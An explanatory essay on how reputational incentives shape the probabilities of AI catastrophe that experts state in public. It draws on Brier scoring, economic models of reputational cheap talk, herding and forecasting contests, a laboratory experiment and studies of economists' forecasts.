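# Reputational rewards and penalties for stating high or low probabilities of AI catastrophe

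## Why estimates of AI catastrophe are rewarded before they can be scored

A stated probability of AI catastrophe is a person's public estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will kill everyone or do permanent damage on a comparable scale. People who work on AI call it "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". The term started as slang on internet forums around 2009. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several famous researchers began to warn about a technology they had helped to build. By the autumn of 2026, senators, chief executives and television presenters were arguing over individual figures.

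Those figures vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, Fortune (2026) reported in June. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, publicly backed Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes Hubinger as saying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has given a figure of 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

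Yann LeCun is at the other end. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and in 2024 TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave his figure as below 0.01%. He was still not worried "at all" in October 2026, after a string of incidents with rogue AI agents, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Less famous people mostly fall in between. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century, the median answer was 5% and the mean 14.4%, a gap that points to a minority with very high answers. In a forecasting tournament, specialists put extinction at 3% and generalist forecasters put it below 1%, according to Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?*

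Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. Axios notes that "doom" means extinction to some of them, and to others the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control. Reports even differ on what the same person's estimate refers to. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, gives Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, while Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, gives it as the chance of societal collapse. Hinton has also changed his time horizon. He told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. If the danger is spread evenly over time, a 10% chance over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, and a 10% chance over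 ten years is about 1% a year, so someone who keeps the percentage but shortens the horizon from thirty years to ten has roughly tripled the implied annual risk.

### What a score would need

Forecasters say a question "resolves" when its outcome becomes known and they can score forecasts of it. A forecast of rain for tomorrow resolves tomorrow night. Hubinger's question resolves in September 2036 at the latest, and Hinton's thirty years run into the 2050s. Some statements can never resolve against the speaker. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Emad Mostaque, co-founder of the AI company Stability AI, giving 50% over "an undefined time period". Without an end date, that question can never resolve "no". Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction is "not zero",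 which is compatible with both one in a million and nine in ten.

For a question that does resolve, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a grade. The best known is the Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for one that was certain and wrong, so lower is better.

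The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. The expected score, where lower is better, is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q, so any exaggeration or understatement worsens the expected score. With a proper rule and enough resolved questions, even someone who cares only about the score does best by reporting honestly.

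For a single question, the grades look like this:

| Stated probability | Score if nothing happens | Score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

If the true chance of an event is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% is right and one who says 1% is too low by a factor of ten. Nine times in ten, the event doesn't happen and the 1% forecaster gets the better score by about 0.01. When it does happen, the 10% forecaster does better by about 0.17. Over several hundred similar questions, the 1% forecaster's rare large losses outweigh the frequent small wins, and the 10% forecaster comes out ahead by an average of 0.008 per question. A single question is too few for the scores to average out this way.

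If an observer starts out thinking the 1% forecaster and the 10% forecaster are equally likely to be right, then by Bayes' rule a quiet outcome should raise the observer's confidence in the 1% forecaster only from 50% to about 52%, because the two forecasters gave that outcome probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90. A catastrophe would raise the observer's confidence in the 10% forecaster from 50% to about 91%. A catastrophe would therefore be much stronger evidence, but if it is extinction, nobody will be left to learn from it. Anyone who grades Hubinger's forecast will be doing so in a world where people survived, and will find that a lower number scored better, whether the chance of extinction had been 10% or one in a million.

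Very high estimates are easier to test than lower ones. If two people gave 10% and 99% probabilities of catastrophe by the same date, and the date passed without one, that outcome would have been 90 times as likely under the 10% forecast. But the highest estimates often come without a deadline.

Some forecasts of catastrophe could still be scored in the usual way because they include outcomes that people would survive. In November 2026, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put "maybe 20%" on AI misalignment disrupting normal life within a year, in a post quoted by Wennerberg (2026) in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* The forecast covers death and enslavement, but also the fallout from a major war or from released bioweapons. Someone will probably be able to score it by the end of 2027, though a single year without such disruption would be weak evidence against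 a 20% forecast.

### What audiences judge in the meantime

People will form an opinion of Evan Hubinger before 2036. A forecaster's reputation is how well informed or able an audience believes the forecaster to be, along with the money, positions and attention that belief brings. The relevant audiences are fellow researchers, funders, employers, the press, public officials and the general public. Because they don't have a score yet, they judge the forecaster by what they can already see.

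Audiences compare an estimate with what they expected to hear, so whether it counts as high or low depends on the audience. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put doom at 70% in 2023 and called people below about 20% "very unreasonable", in a passage that *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reproduces. Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable guess and that 1% would be silly, and 凤凰网 records the presenter's astonishment at the 10% figure. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and called such predictions "hurtful", as Scribner reported. So 10% is too low for Kokotajlo and far too high for Huang, and both made that judgment without an outcome to check it against.

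The same figure also means different things to AI researchers and to the public. Among researchers, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains, but hardly anyone outside the field would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane or a drug. Hinton himself uses the everyday meaning. In remarks relayed by Constantin, he told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. But he had also told CNN in August that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios quotes him. People who hear only the bus comparison will think the figure is firmer than Hinton does.

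Lacking credentials seems to hurt a person's credibility more than having them helps. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that neither Hubinger nor Coxon is an expert in the sense that the public assumes, because Hubinger left college in 2019 and Coxon had three years of experience at AI companies. Hinton has half a century in the field and a Nobel Prize, but Huang responded to him that a claim does not become scientific "just because it comes from a scientist".

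Gold's more basic objection is that the percentages rest mostly on judgment. Epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to study during the COVID pandemic, but no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Gold is right about this, and Hinton more or less agrees. Gold's conclusion that people should warn without numbers is harder to accept, because a statement like Ibrahim's "not zero" gives an audience even less to hold the speaker to than a percentage does.

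Tone also affects how people are judged, and a measured tone can seem competent to colleagues but insincere to everyone else. Wennerberg thinks many people doubt that safety researchers mean what they say because they say it so calmly. In his view, Hubinger sounded like he was sharing a fun fact, and Shlegeris obscured his point with qualifiers. Protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates may look mad to the public, but nobody doubts that they believe what they say.

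Critics on each side question the other's motives. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. O'Connell (2026) argues in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* that apocalyptic talk feeds hype and helps the industry attract investment. LeCun says that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", though he also told Forlini that executives' warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The warnings seem unlikely to be both clever and disastrous marketing, at least for the same buyers. People who give low estimates are open to the same suspicion, since Huang sells AI chips and LeCun has founded an AI company.

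Finally, audiences look at what the speaker has predicted before. About ten years ago, Hinton forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*, AI is now widely used in radiology, but there is still a shortage of radiologists, and Hinton has admitted giving too much weight to image analysis. Huang and Hinton each cite the example that suits him. Huang uses the radiology forecast as a cautionary tale and says that the doomers' "track record is literally horrible". Hinton replies that a few years ago people dismissed rogue AI agents that talk to each other as science fiction, and that "it's all happened".

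The six audiences disagree, and an estimate that pleases one can hurt its author's reputation with another. Both alarm and optimism had support in Washington in September 2026. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*), while Huang's optimism matched the position of President Trump, who wanted faster AI development to compete with China.

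### Sincere, accurate, profitable

People arguing about p(doom) tend to conflate three separate questions: whether the speaker believes the number, whether it is right, and whether stating it benefits the speaker.

A public estimate may not show what the speaker privately believes. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that senior people at AI companies "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If that is true, some public estimates are lower than the speakers' actual beliefs. In June 2024, Hinton gave his own independent impression as above 50%, and his view after taking other people's opinions into account as 10% to 20%. Both numbers can be sincere, but an audience that hears only the second will not know how much it reflects his own impression.

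A sincere or popular estimate is not necessarily accurate. Lichtenberg uses Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade," in which a claim, true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence about the size of the risk, and neither is the abuse he received. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the idea of extinction by 2030 but also defended Coxon against people who had misstated his seniority and called him a political operative.

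Whether an estimate is rewarded depends on its audience. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has said of people who theorize about science-fiction outcomes that it "makes them sound smart", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'*. That may explain why some people say alarming things, but a person can sound smart and still be sincere and right. The business professor Erik Gordon similarly distinguished Huang's self-interest from his sincerity, telling Axios, for *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), that Huang is "talking his own book" and is also genuinely a techno-optimist.

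## Why forecasters who want to look well informed move toward the expected answer

Forecasters can gain by misstating their beliefs even when they have nothing to sell. Economists study this with a model called reputational cheap talk, in which an expert can make any statement without direct penalty, and an audience uses the statement to judge how well informed the expert is. The expert wants only to look well informed and doesn't care what the audience does with the forecast. In most versions of the model, the expert does not report honestly, even though accuracy makes a forecaster look good.

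*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen 2006) presents a standard version of this argument. In its model, economic forecasters predict a number on a continuous scale, such as next year's growth rate. A forecast of the year in which AI will match human abilities has the same form. A probability of catastrophe concerns a yes-or-no event, so it needs a simpler version of the model, described afterward.

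### Why honesty fails

Everyone starts with the same prior belief about the outcome, a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and precision ν. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high ν means a firm shared expectation. The forecaster then privately sees a signal s, which is the true outcome plus a random error with precision τ. More talented forecasters get signals with smaller errors, but neither the forecaster nor the audience yet knows how talented this forecaster is. After the forecaster publishes a forecast, the audience sees the outcome, compares the two, and revises its opinion of the forecaster's talent.

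An honest forecaster reports the best estimate from the signal and the prior together:

h(s) = [τ/(τ + ν)] · s + [ν/(τ + ν)] · μ

Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, a forecaster's own signal is 6%, and the two are equally precise. An honest forecaster would say 4%, moving halfway to the expected answer, because the shared expectation is evidence too. Hinton made a similar adjustment when he lowered his own estimate in light of other people's opinions. He stated both figures, so his listeners could see how far he had moved.

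If the audience trusts the forecaster to be honest, it will infer from a forecast of 4% that the signal was 6%. It will then judge the forecaster's talent by how close 6% comes to actual growth. But the forecaster's best guess is 4%, so a signal of 6% will probably look about two points off. The forecaster would rather seem to have received a signal of 4%. An honest person with that signal would have reported 3%, so the forecaster reports 3%.

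This is shading: reporting a number closer to the audience's expected answer than one's own belief. In general the shaded forecast is

d(s) = [τ/(τ + ν)]² · s + (1 − [τ/(τ + ν)]²) · μ

In the example, the weight on the forecaster's own signal drops from one half to one quarter. The temptation to move toward the expected answer disappears if the signal is perfect or if there is no shared expectation.

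A scoring rule fixed in advance would not have this effect. A forecaster graded only on how close the published number is to the outcome does best by saying 4%, and Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that an audience able to commit to such a rule would get honest forecasts. The effect arises when people use the forecast to judge what the forecaster knew, which is a sensible thing for an employer or a journalist to do.

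This kind of shading fools only an audience that takes forecasts at face value. An audience that knows the formula can work out from a forecast of 3% that the signal was 6%, which gives the forecaster a reason to shade further. No reporting rule that lets the audience recover the exact signal can last, because the forecaster would always prefer to be credited with a signal nearer the expected answer.

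Forecasts can remain vague, however. In the simplest equilibrium (where nobody gains by changing behavior), the forecaster reveals only whether the signal was above or below the shared expectation. Suppose the prior and the signal's error both have a standard deviation of two percentage points. Then every forecaster with a signal above 2% in effect predicts growth of about 3.1%, and everyone with a signal below 2% predicts about 0.9%. Someone who privately believes 4% and someone who privately believes 2.1% both say 3.1%, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. Across all forecasters, these errors average out to zero, so the forecasts are imprecise but not biased.

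An audience that has never thought about the forecaster's incentives will therefore get biased forecasts and believe them, while one that understands those incentives well will get forecasts that are merely vague.

### Direction without intensity

Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) found a stricter limit in an earlier paper, *Professional Advice*. Their experts could choose from as many messages as there were signals, but in equilibrium at most two messages carried any information. An expert could credibly convey the direction of the evidence but not its intensity. If there were three informative messages (low, middle and high), an expert whose signal fell on the border between low and middle would have to find those two equally attractive, and an expert on the border between middle and high would have to be indifferent between those two. In their model, both conditions cannot hold at once.

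That result depends on the particular mathematical form assumed for the signals. If something like it holds for AI, an audience could learn from a researcher that the risk is higher than it had thought, but not whether the researcher believes 20% or 80%. Stating a precise figure would not help, because listeners would have no reason to trust the precision.

When the shared expectation is firm enough, every expert wants to be on its side whatever their signal, so the audience learns nothing from the forecast, not even the signal's direction. In the 1999 model, this happens for a yes-or-no event whenever the prior is below one third or above two thirds, however good the expert's reputation. The audience also learns nothing if it never sees the outcome, unless its expectations are exactly balanced. Forecasts of human extinction come close to having both a firm shared expectation and an outcome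 the audience never sees.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows the size of the incentive. The prior probability of catastrophe is 10%. Half of all experts are able and get a private signal that is always right, while the other half get a signal decided by a coin flip. No expert knows which group they are in, and the audience expects honest reports.

Among 1,000 separate cases of this kind, 100 would end in catastrophe. Able experts handling half the cases would receive 50 alarming signals and 450 reassuring ones, while coin-flippers handling the other half would receive 250 of each. Able experts would therefore account for 50 of the 300 alarms (17%) and 450 of the 700 reassuring reports (64%). If the audience never sees the outcome, those percentages are the probabilities it would assign to a forecaster being able after each report. The audience would be right to think less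 of forecasters who raise alarms, because most alarms at this prior are noise.

If the audience sees the outcome, a wrong report shows that the expert is a coin-flipper, and the audience's belief that the expert is able falls to zero. A correct report raises that belief to 67%, because 500 able experts and 250 lucky coin-flippers will have been correct. The expert must report before the outcome is known. Of the 300 alarming signals, 75 precede a catastrophe, so an expert who receives one puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. Reporting the signal honestly therefore gives the expert an expected reputation of 17% (a quarter of 67%), compared with 50% (three quarters of 67%) for denying it.

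| Report by an expert with the alarming signal | Reputation if the outcome is never seen | Expected reputation if the outcome is seen |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophe" (honest) | 17% | 17% |
| "No catastrophe" (denial) | 64% | 50% |
| Gain from denial | 48 points | 33 points |

Scoring the forecast thus reduces the gain from misreporting but doesn't remove it. The gain disappears only if the alarming signal makes catastrophe at least as likely as not, which for these experts requires a prior of at least 25%. By the same reasoning, an expert with a reassuring signal gains from misreporting it if the prior is above 75%.

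*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) gives the general condition. If T is average ability on a scale from 0 to 1, honest reporting is possible when the prior lies between (1 − T)/2 and (1 + T)/2. Here T is one half, so the range is 25% to 75%. But honesty is possible in that range only because the model has just two signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that with finely graded signals, full honesty is impossible for almost any prior, because a forecaster can nearly always gain by slightly adjusting the report.

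Misreporting doesn't help experts as a group. When everyone says "no catastrophe", the audience learns to ignore the statement and still gives each expert a 50% chance of being able, which is also the average reputation when experts are honest. But the audience is worse off, because its estimate of the probability of catastrophe stays at 10%, whereas an honest alarm would have raised it to 25% and an honest reassurance would have lowered it to just under 4%.

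If the prior is 90% instead, the results reverse. An expert with a reassuring signal now has a reputation of 17% after reporting it and 64% after sounding the alarm. A researcher with encouraging evidence would therefore be under pressure to play it down among people who share Kokotajlo's view of the risk, while one with alarming evidence would face the same pressure among the AI researchers whose median answer was 5%. Members of each community would move their stated estimates toward the answer expected there, and the gap between the communities could last even if members of both were privately seeing the same evidence.

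This symmetry fails if the catastrophe is extinction, because nobody would survive to credit a forecaster who correctly raised the alarm. The expected reputation from honesty in the right-hand column then drops from 17% to zero, while denial still yields 50%. In a community with a 90% prior, it is also true that only forecasters who offered reassurance could be rewarded once the question is resolved. Any pressure toward alarm there has to come from what people think of the forecaster before then.

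### Copying other experts

The expert in these examples speaks alone and moves toward what the audience thinks, whereas herding usually refers to experts following one another. Devenow and Welch (1996) define herding in its most general form as behavior that is correlated across individuals. They warn that investors who all buy the same stocks may simply have received the same information. Similar estimates from AI researchers are likewise weak evidence that anyone is copying.

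Economists distinguish two reasons for copying others. In statistical herding, people want to be right, and they copy because earlier choices give stronger evidence than their own information. In reputational herding, an expert suppresses private information to look competent.

The classic model of reputational herding comes from *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), which showed that managers can have good career reasons to copy other managers' investments and ignore what they privately know. In the model, managers decide in turn. The crucial assumption, as Moreno de Barreda puts it in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, is that smart managers observe "a piece of the same truth" while dumb ones observe unrelated noise, so agreeing with other managers is itself a sign of ability.

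Suppose half of all managers are able, two able managers always get the same signal, and good and bad investments are equally likely. A second manager whose signal contradicts the first one's then has only a 33% chance of being able, down from 50%. Revealing the disagreement would hurt the second manager's reputation, while copying the first manager keeps the chance at 50%. If the investment then fails, both managers were wrong together, and the market can attribute the failure to something even able people could not have foreseen, which economists call sharing the blame.

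Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that copying generally doesn't require this correlation between able managers' signals, although Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did. The original model assumed a prior at which a manager's signal reveals nothing about the manager's ability, which in the symmetric case is exactly 50%. At other priors, the second manager may copy even if able managers' errors are unrelated, because the first manager's choice has changed what the audience expects. In a long enough line of such experts, copying is certain to begin eventually. Correlated signals give managers a further motive to copy.

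Both motives could operate among AI researchers. Each prominent estimate changes the answer that audiences expect from the next person. Researchers also read the same papers and use the same systems, so if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong together. An expert who gave 5% alongside everyone else can say afterward that the whole field was wrong, but an expert who gave 60% or 0.01% and was wrong can't use that defense.

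### A laboratory test

Researchers can rarely observe real forecasters' private information, so it is hard to tell whether forecasters are withholding it. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, avoided this problem by recreating the yes-or-no model in a laboratory at Bocconi University in Milan, with almost the same structure as the worked example.

A participant acting as reporter saw the outer shell of a ball, which was blue or orange. The shell was the signal, and a hidden core, also blue or orange, was the outcome. Half the time the ball came from an informative urn, in which shell and core always matched. Otherwise it came from an urn in which the shell was equally likely to be blue or orange, whatever the color of the core. The reporter announced a color. An evaluator then saw the announcement and the core and stated the probability that the ball had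 come from the informative urn. The reporter earned up to one euro a round in proportion to that probability, and so could make money only by looking well informed.

In some rounds 60% of the cores were blue, and in others 80% were. Reporters could lie only by calling an orange shell blue, and they had to decide in advance whether to do so. If orange stands for catastrophe, the two conditions correspond to prior probabilities of catastrophe of 40% and 20%. Honest reporting can be an equilibrium only up to a limit of 75% blue cores, so it can be one in the first condition but not in the second.

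The experiment had 94 participants, who each played 64 rounds. In the later rounds, when they had more experience, reporters chose the honest plan 49% of the time with six blue cores and 37% of the time with eight. A firmer shared expectation made them less honest, which fits the theory. But with six blue cores, about half of the plans were dishonest even though honest reporters gained slightly more reputation, by 2.4 points on a scale of 100. With eight, dishonest reporters gained 10.4 points more.

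The averages obscure large differences between individuals. Meloso and colleagues found that 41% of reporters lied most of the time in both conditions, and that 30% were mostly honest in both, even when it cost them money. Only 15% were honest when the outcome was fairly open and lied when it was not, which is the case of interest in the theory. The consistently honest group may dislike lying. A similar share of AI researchers might ignore these incentives, though a game for small stakes can't establish that.

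The evaluators departed further from the theory. They put more weight on the accuracy of a "blue" report in the condition where more reporters were lying, when they should have put less, because the report revealed less about what the reporter had seen. With eight blue cores, they gave a "blue" report that proved wrong an average rating of 30%, when the reporters' actual behavior justified 44%. The evaluators behaved as though an accurate report was a sign of honesty and an inaccurate one a sign of lying. Since "blue" was usually accurate in that condition whether or not the reporter was honest, they trusted reporters more there, even though lying was more common.

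Evaluators punished wrong "blue" reports too harshly, which reduced the reward for lying, but not by enough to make honesty the better choice.

Evaluators also gave reporters lower average ratings for wrongly announcing orange, the unlikely color (15% to 17%), than for wrongly announcing blue, the likely one (30% to 35%). Much of that difference is rational under the rules of the game. Nobody could fake an "orange" report, so a wrong one proved that the ball came from the uninformative urn. A wrong "blue" report might have come from a well-informed reporter who had seen orange and lied. When people suspect experts of shifting their reports toward the expected answer, a false reassurance damages an expert's reputation less than a false alarm, partly because the expert may have known the truth.

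To find out what would restore honesty, the experimenters replaced the human evaluators with computers. When 47 new reporters faced a program that always treated their reports as honest, the share of honest plans with six blue cores rose by 17 percentage points, to about two thirds. With eight blue cores, this program made no difference. Another 48 reporters faced a program that started out neutral and learned from experience, and they behaved as reporters had with human evaluators.

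Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable* quotes Ottaviani's advice to trust experts more "when the phenomenon to forecast is more uncertain". Here "uncertain" means that the shared prior is near 50%, whereas people who call AI risk uncertain usually mean that nobody knows how to estimate it. The advice therefore doesn't apply when the audience takes survival for granted, and experts have little reason to be candid with such an audience. In the same article, Nunnari recommends judging experts by their later accuracy instead of by their advice, which the evaluators in the laboratory could do because they saw the core of every ball.

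### How well the assumptions fit AI

The basic model assumes that the expert and the audience share a prior. In the AI debate they often don't, and this changes the incentives. Take an expert whose own prior is 50%, speaking to an audience whose prior is 10%, with abilities as in the worked example. An alarming signal raises this expert's estimate to 75%. If the audience will see the outcome, the expert expects a reputation of 50% from reporting the signal honestly and only 17% from denying it, so the expert reports it, expecting to be proved right. If the audience will never see the outcome, it judges the expert by its own prior alone, and reporting the signal still gives a reputation of 17%, compared with 64% for denying it.

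People who disagree with their audience have the most to gain from a question that resolves. Someone who predicts a survivable AI disaster within five years, or predicts that there won't be one, can hope to be vindicated, but someone who predicts extinction can't. Their remaining option is to find an audience with a different prior, which is fairly easy because opinions about AI vary so much. The model has a single audience, so it leaves out both this choice and what happens when a number meant for one audience reaches all the others.

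The assumption that experts have no stake in the listener's decision fits the AI debate badly. Hinton wants governments to act on his warnings, and Jensen Huang sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. An expert who wants a particular decision has a reason to overstate or understate the risk, depending on the decision, even with no reputation to protect. Coxon claims that senior people at AI companies tone down their fears in public, which matches shading toward the expected answer almost exactly. But this is one person's account, and those executives also have products to sell and regulators to reassure. They could be toning down their fears to look competent or to avoid regulation, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

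The model also assumes that forecasters know no more about their own talent than the audience does. If they do know more, they can be tempted to move away from the expected answer instead. Better-informed people tend to hold beliefs further from the shared expectation because they have better reasons to depart from it, so an extreme forecast can signal ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that forecasters who know their own ability are tempted to exaggerate when the audience expects them to report their best estimates honestly. In their examples, equilibrium forecasts always convey some information, however firm the prior, because the ablest experts are confident enough to contradict it.

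The basic model assumes that forecasters do not know how skilled they are, which is a serious weakness for most kinds of forecasting. An economist with twenty years of resolved forecasts has a fair idea of their own skill, and forecasters who know they are skilled are tempted to exaggerate. Published earnings forecasts do lean toward exaggeration, although contests for attention can also explain this. The assumption is more plausible for AI catastrophe. Nobody has had any feedback on forecasts of human extinction, so nobody has had the chance to discover a talent for them, and Hinton, who calls such figures guesses, does not seem to claim one. But people who merely believe they have the talent would also be tempted to exaggerate, and they would have no feedback to correct them.

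## When an extreme forecast pays

Forecasters also have a reason to exaggerate when audiences remember only who came first, which is easier than checking how far every forecast missed. Ottaviani and Sørensen cover this case with a second model, alongside their model of reputational cheap talk. It is a forecasting contest in which only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. Their main example is the Wall Street Journal's twice-yearly survey of economists, after which the newspaper typically published a write-up of the most accurate one.

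### The winner-take-all contest

The setup is the same as before, except that a very large number of forecasters publish at once and those who forecast the outcome correctly split the prize. A forecaster's expected share of the prize is therefore the chance that the forecast is right, divided by the number of winners if it is.

A forecaster is most likely to be right when giving an honest forecast. The chance of being right is nearly flat around that peak, so a small move away barely lowers it. But everyone else's forecasts lean toward the shared expectation, so the number of rivals falls steadily with distance from it. By moving slightly farther from the shared expectation, the forecaster becomes only a little less likely to win and gets a noticeably larger share of the prize after winning.

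In the earlier example, everyone expected growth of 2%, and a forecaster with an equally precise signal of 6% would honestly have said 4%. If all the rivals are honest, this forecaster does best by ignoring the shared expectation and publishing 6%. But the rivals can work this out too. As they spread outward, the outlying forecasts become more crowded and the temptation weakens. In equilibrium the weight on the private signal is

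C = [√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ] / 2ν

where τ is again the precision of the signal and ν that of the shared expectation. When the two are equal, C is about 0.62 instead of the honest 0.5, and the forecaster says 4.5%. A reader who knows the formula can work backward from 4.5% to the signal of 6%, so exaggeration destroys no information. It misleads only people who take the forecast at face value.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that competition pushes forecasts of a yes-or-no event toward zero or one. Suppose you believe an event has a 10% chance, your only rival will say 5%, and the better Brier score wins. By your own estimate, you have a 10% chance of winning if you say 10%, because you win only if the event happens, but a 90% chance if you say 4%, because you then win if it doesn't. Your rival has the same reason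 to go below 4%, and so on down to zero.

With more forecasters, some do better by choosing the opposite extreme. Suppose 1,000 forecasters all believe the probability is 10%, and the prize is split among those who score best. Once one person has said 0% and another has said 100%, anyone who says 10% is certain to lose. Nobody gains by switching when 900 people say 0% and 100 say 100%, because a 90% chance of 1/900 of the prize is worth the same as a 10% chance of 1/100 of it. The published forecasts still average 10%, even though nobody publishes that number.

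This is a simple case of a result from Laster, Bennett and Geoum's *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999). In their model, forecasters who have identical information and want only publicity spread their forecasts across the possible outcomes in proportion to each outcome's probability. An outsider would think the forecasters sharply disagreed, even though they all hold the same beliefs.

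Some contestants openly play this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games. Landgraf modeled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a contestant a better chance of winning the prize.

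### What forecast errors show

The two models make opposite predictions about errors. The table continues the growth example, in which the outcome averages 4% after a signal of 6%.

| How the forecaster reports | Weight on own signal | Published forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 0.50 | 4.0% | none |
| Shading, to a trusting audience | 0.25 | 3.0% | 1.0 point too low |
| To win a contest | 0.62 | 4.5% | 0.5 points too high |

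If forecasters are shading, those who go above the consensus should on average have gone higher still. If they are competing for a prize, they should on average have stayed closer to it. (Neither pattern appears if the audience sees through the shading.)

Most of the data point to exaggeration. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite work that found strong exaggeration in stock analysts' earnings forecasts after accounting for what was publicly known at the time. Laster and colleagues report a similar result from Ehrbeck and Waldmann's 1996 study of interest-rate forecasts. For every 0.1 point that a forecaster moved above the previous month's consensus, the error rose by 0.056 to 0.079 points, so on average more than half of the departure from the consensus was a mistake.

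It is less clear that contests are the cause. Ehrbeck and Waldmann thought overconfidence explained their result better than strategy did. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* finds that individuals revise their forecasts too much, even those who don't call themselves professional forecasters. Those people have little publicity to gain, so at least part of the pattern is probably psychological. Other economists doubt the statistics because the same surprise affects every forecaster at once, so a hundred errors may amount to only a few independent ones.

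### Who strays from the consensus

A better test of the contest model is whether forecasters with more to gain from publicity stray further from the consensus. Laster and colleagues studied 1,197 forecasts of annual US economic growth, made over twenty years by 129 firms for the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. They expected industrial corporations to care most about accuracy, because they use forecasts for their own planning, and independent consultants to care most about publicity, because they need clients to notice them. The corporations' forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points, the banks' by about 0.41 and the independent consultants' by 0.82.

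The independents also made the largest errors. Type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasters strayed from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it. The independents wanted to be different and didn't mind in which direction. The consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records, so any firm that cared only about accuracy could have copied it.

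In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Owen Lamont found that economists also make bolder forecasts as they age. He used the year-end forecasts that Business Week published from 1971 to 1992, which came from 118 economists and 15 computer models. With every ten years of extra experience, economists' growth forecasts moved another 0.22 points from the consensus, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), and became less accurate. Age itself was probably not the reason, since forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little, while the 11 who founded firms bearing their own names became much more extreme. Philip Tetlock later found that well-known political experts were less accurate than obscure ones.

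Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradict Lamont's. A weaker pull toward extremes in this survey would fit the publicity explanation, since the survey doesn't reveal who made which forecast and so can't make anyone famous. But Ottaviani and Sørensen read Stark's results as evidence that anonymous forecasters face much the same incentives as named ones.

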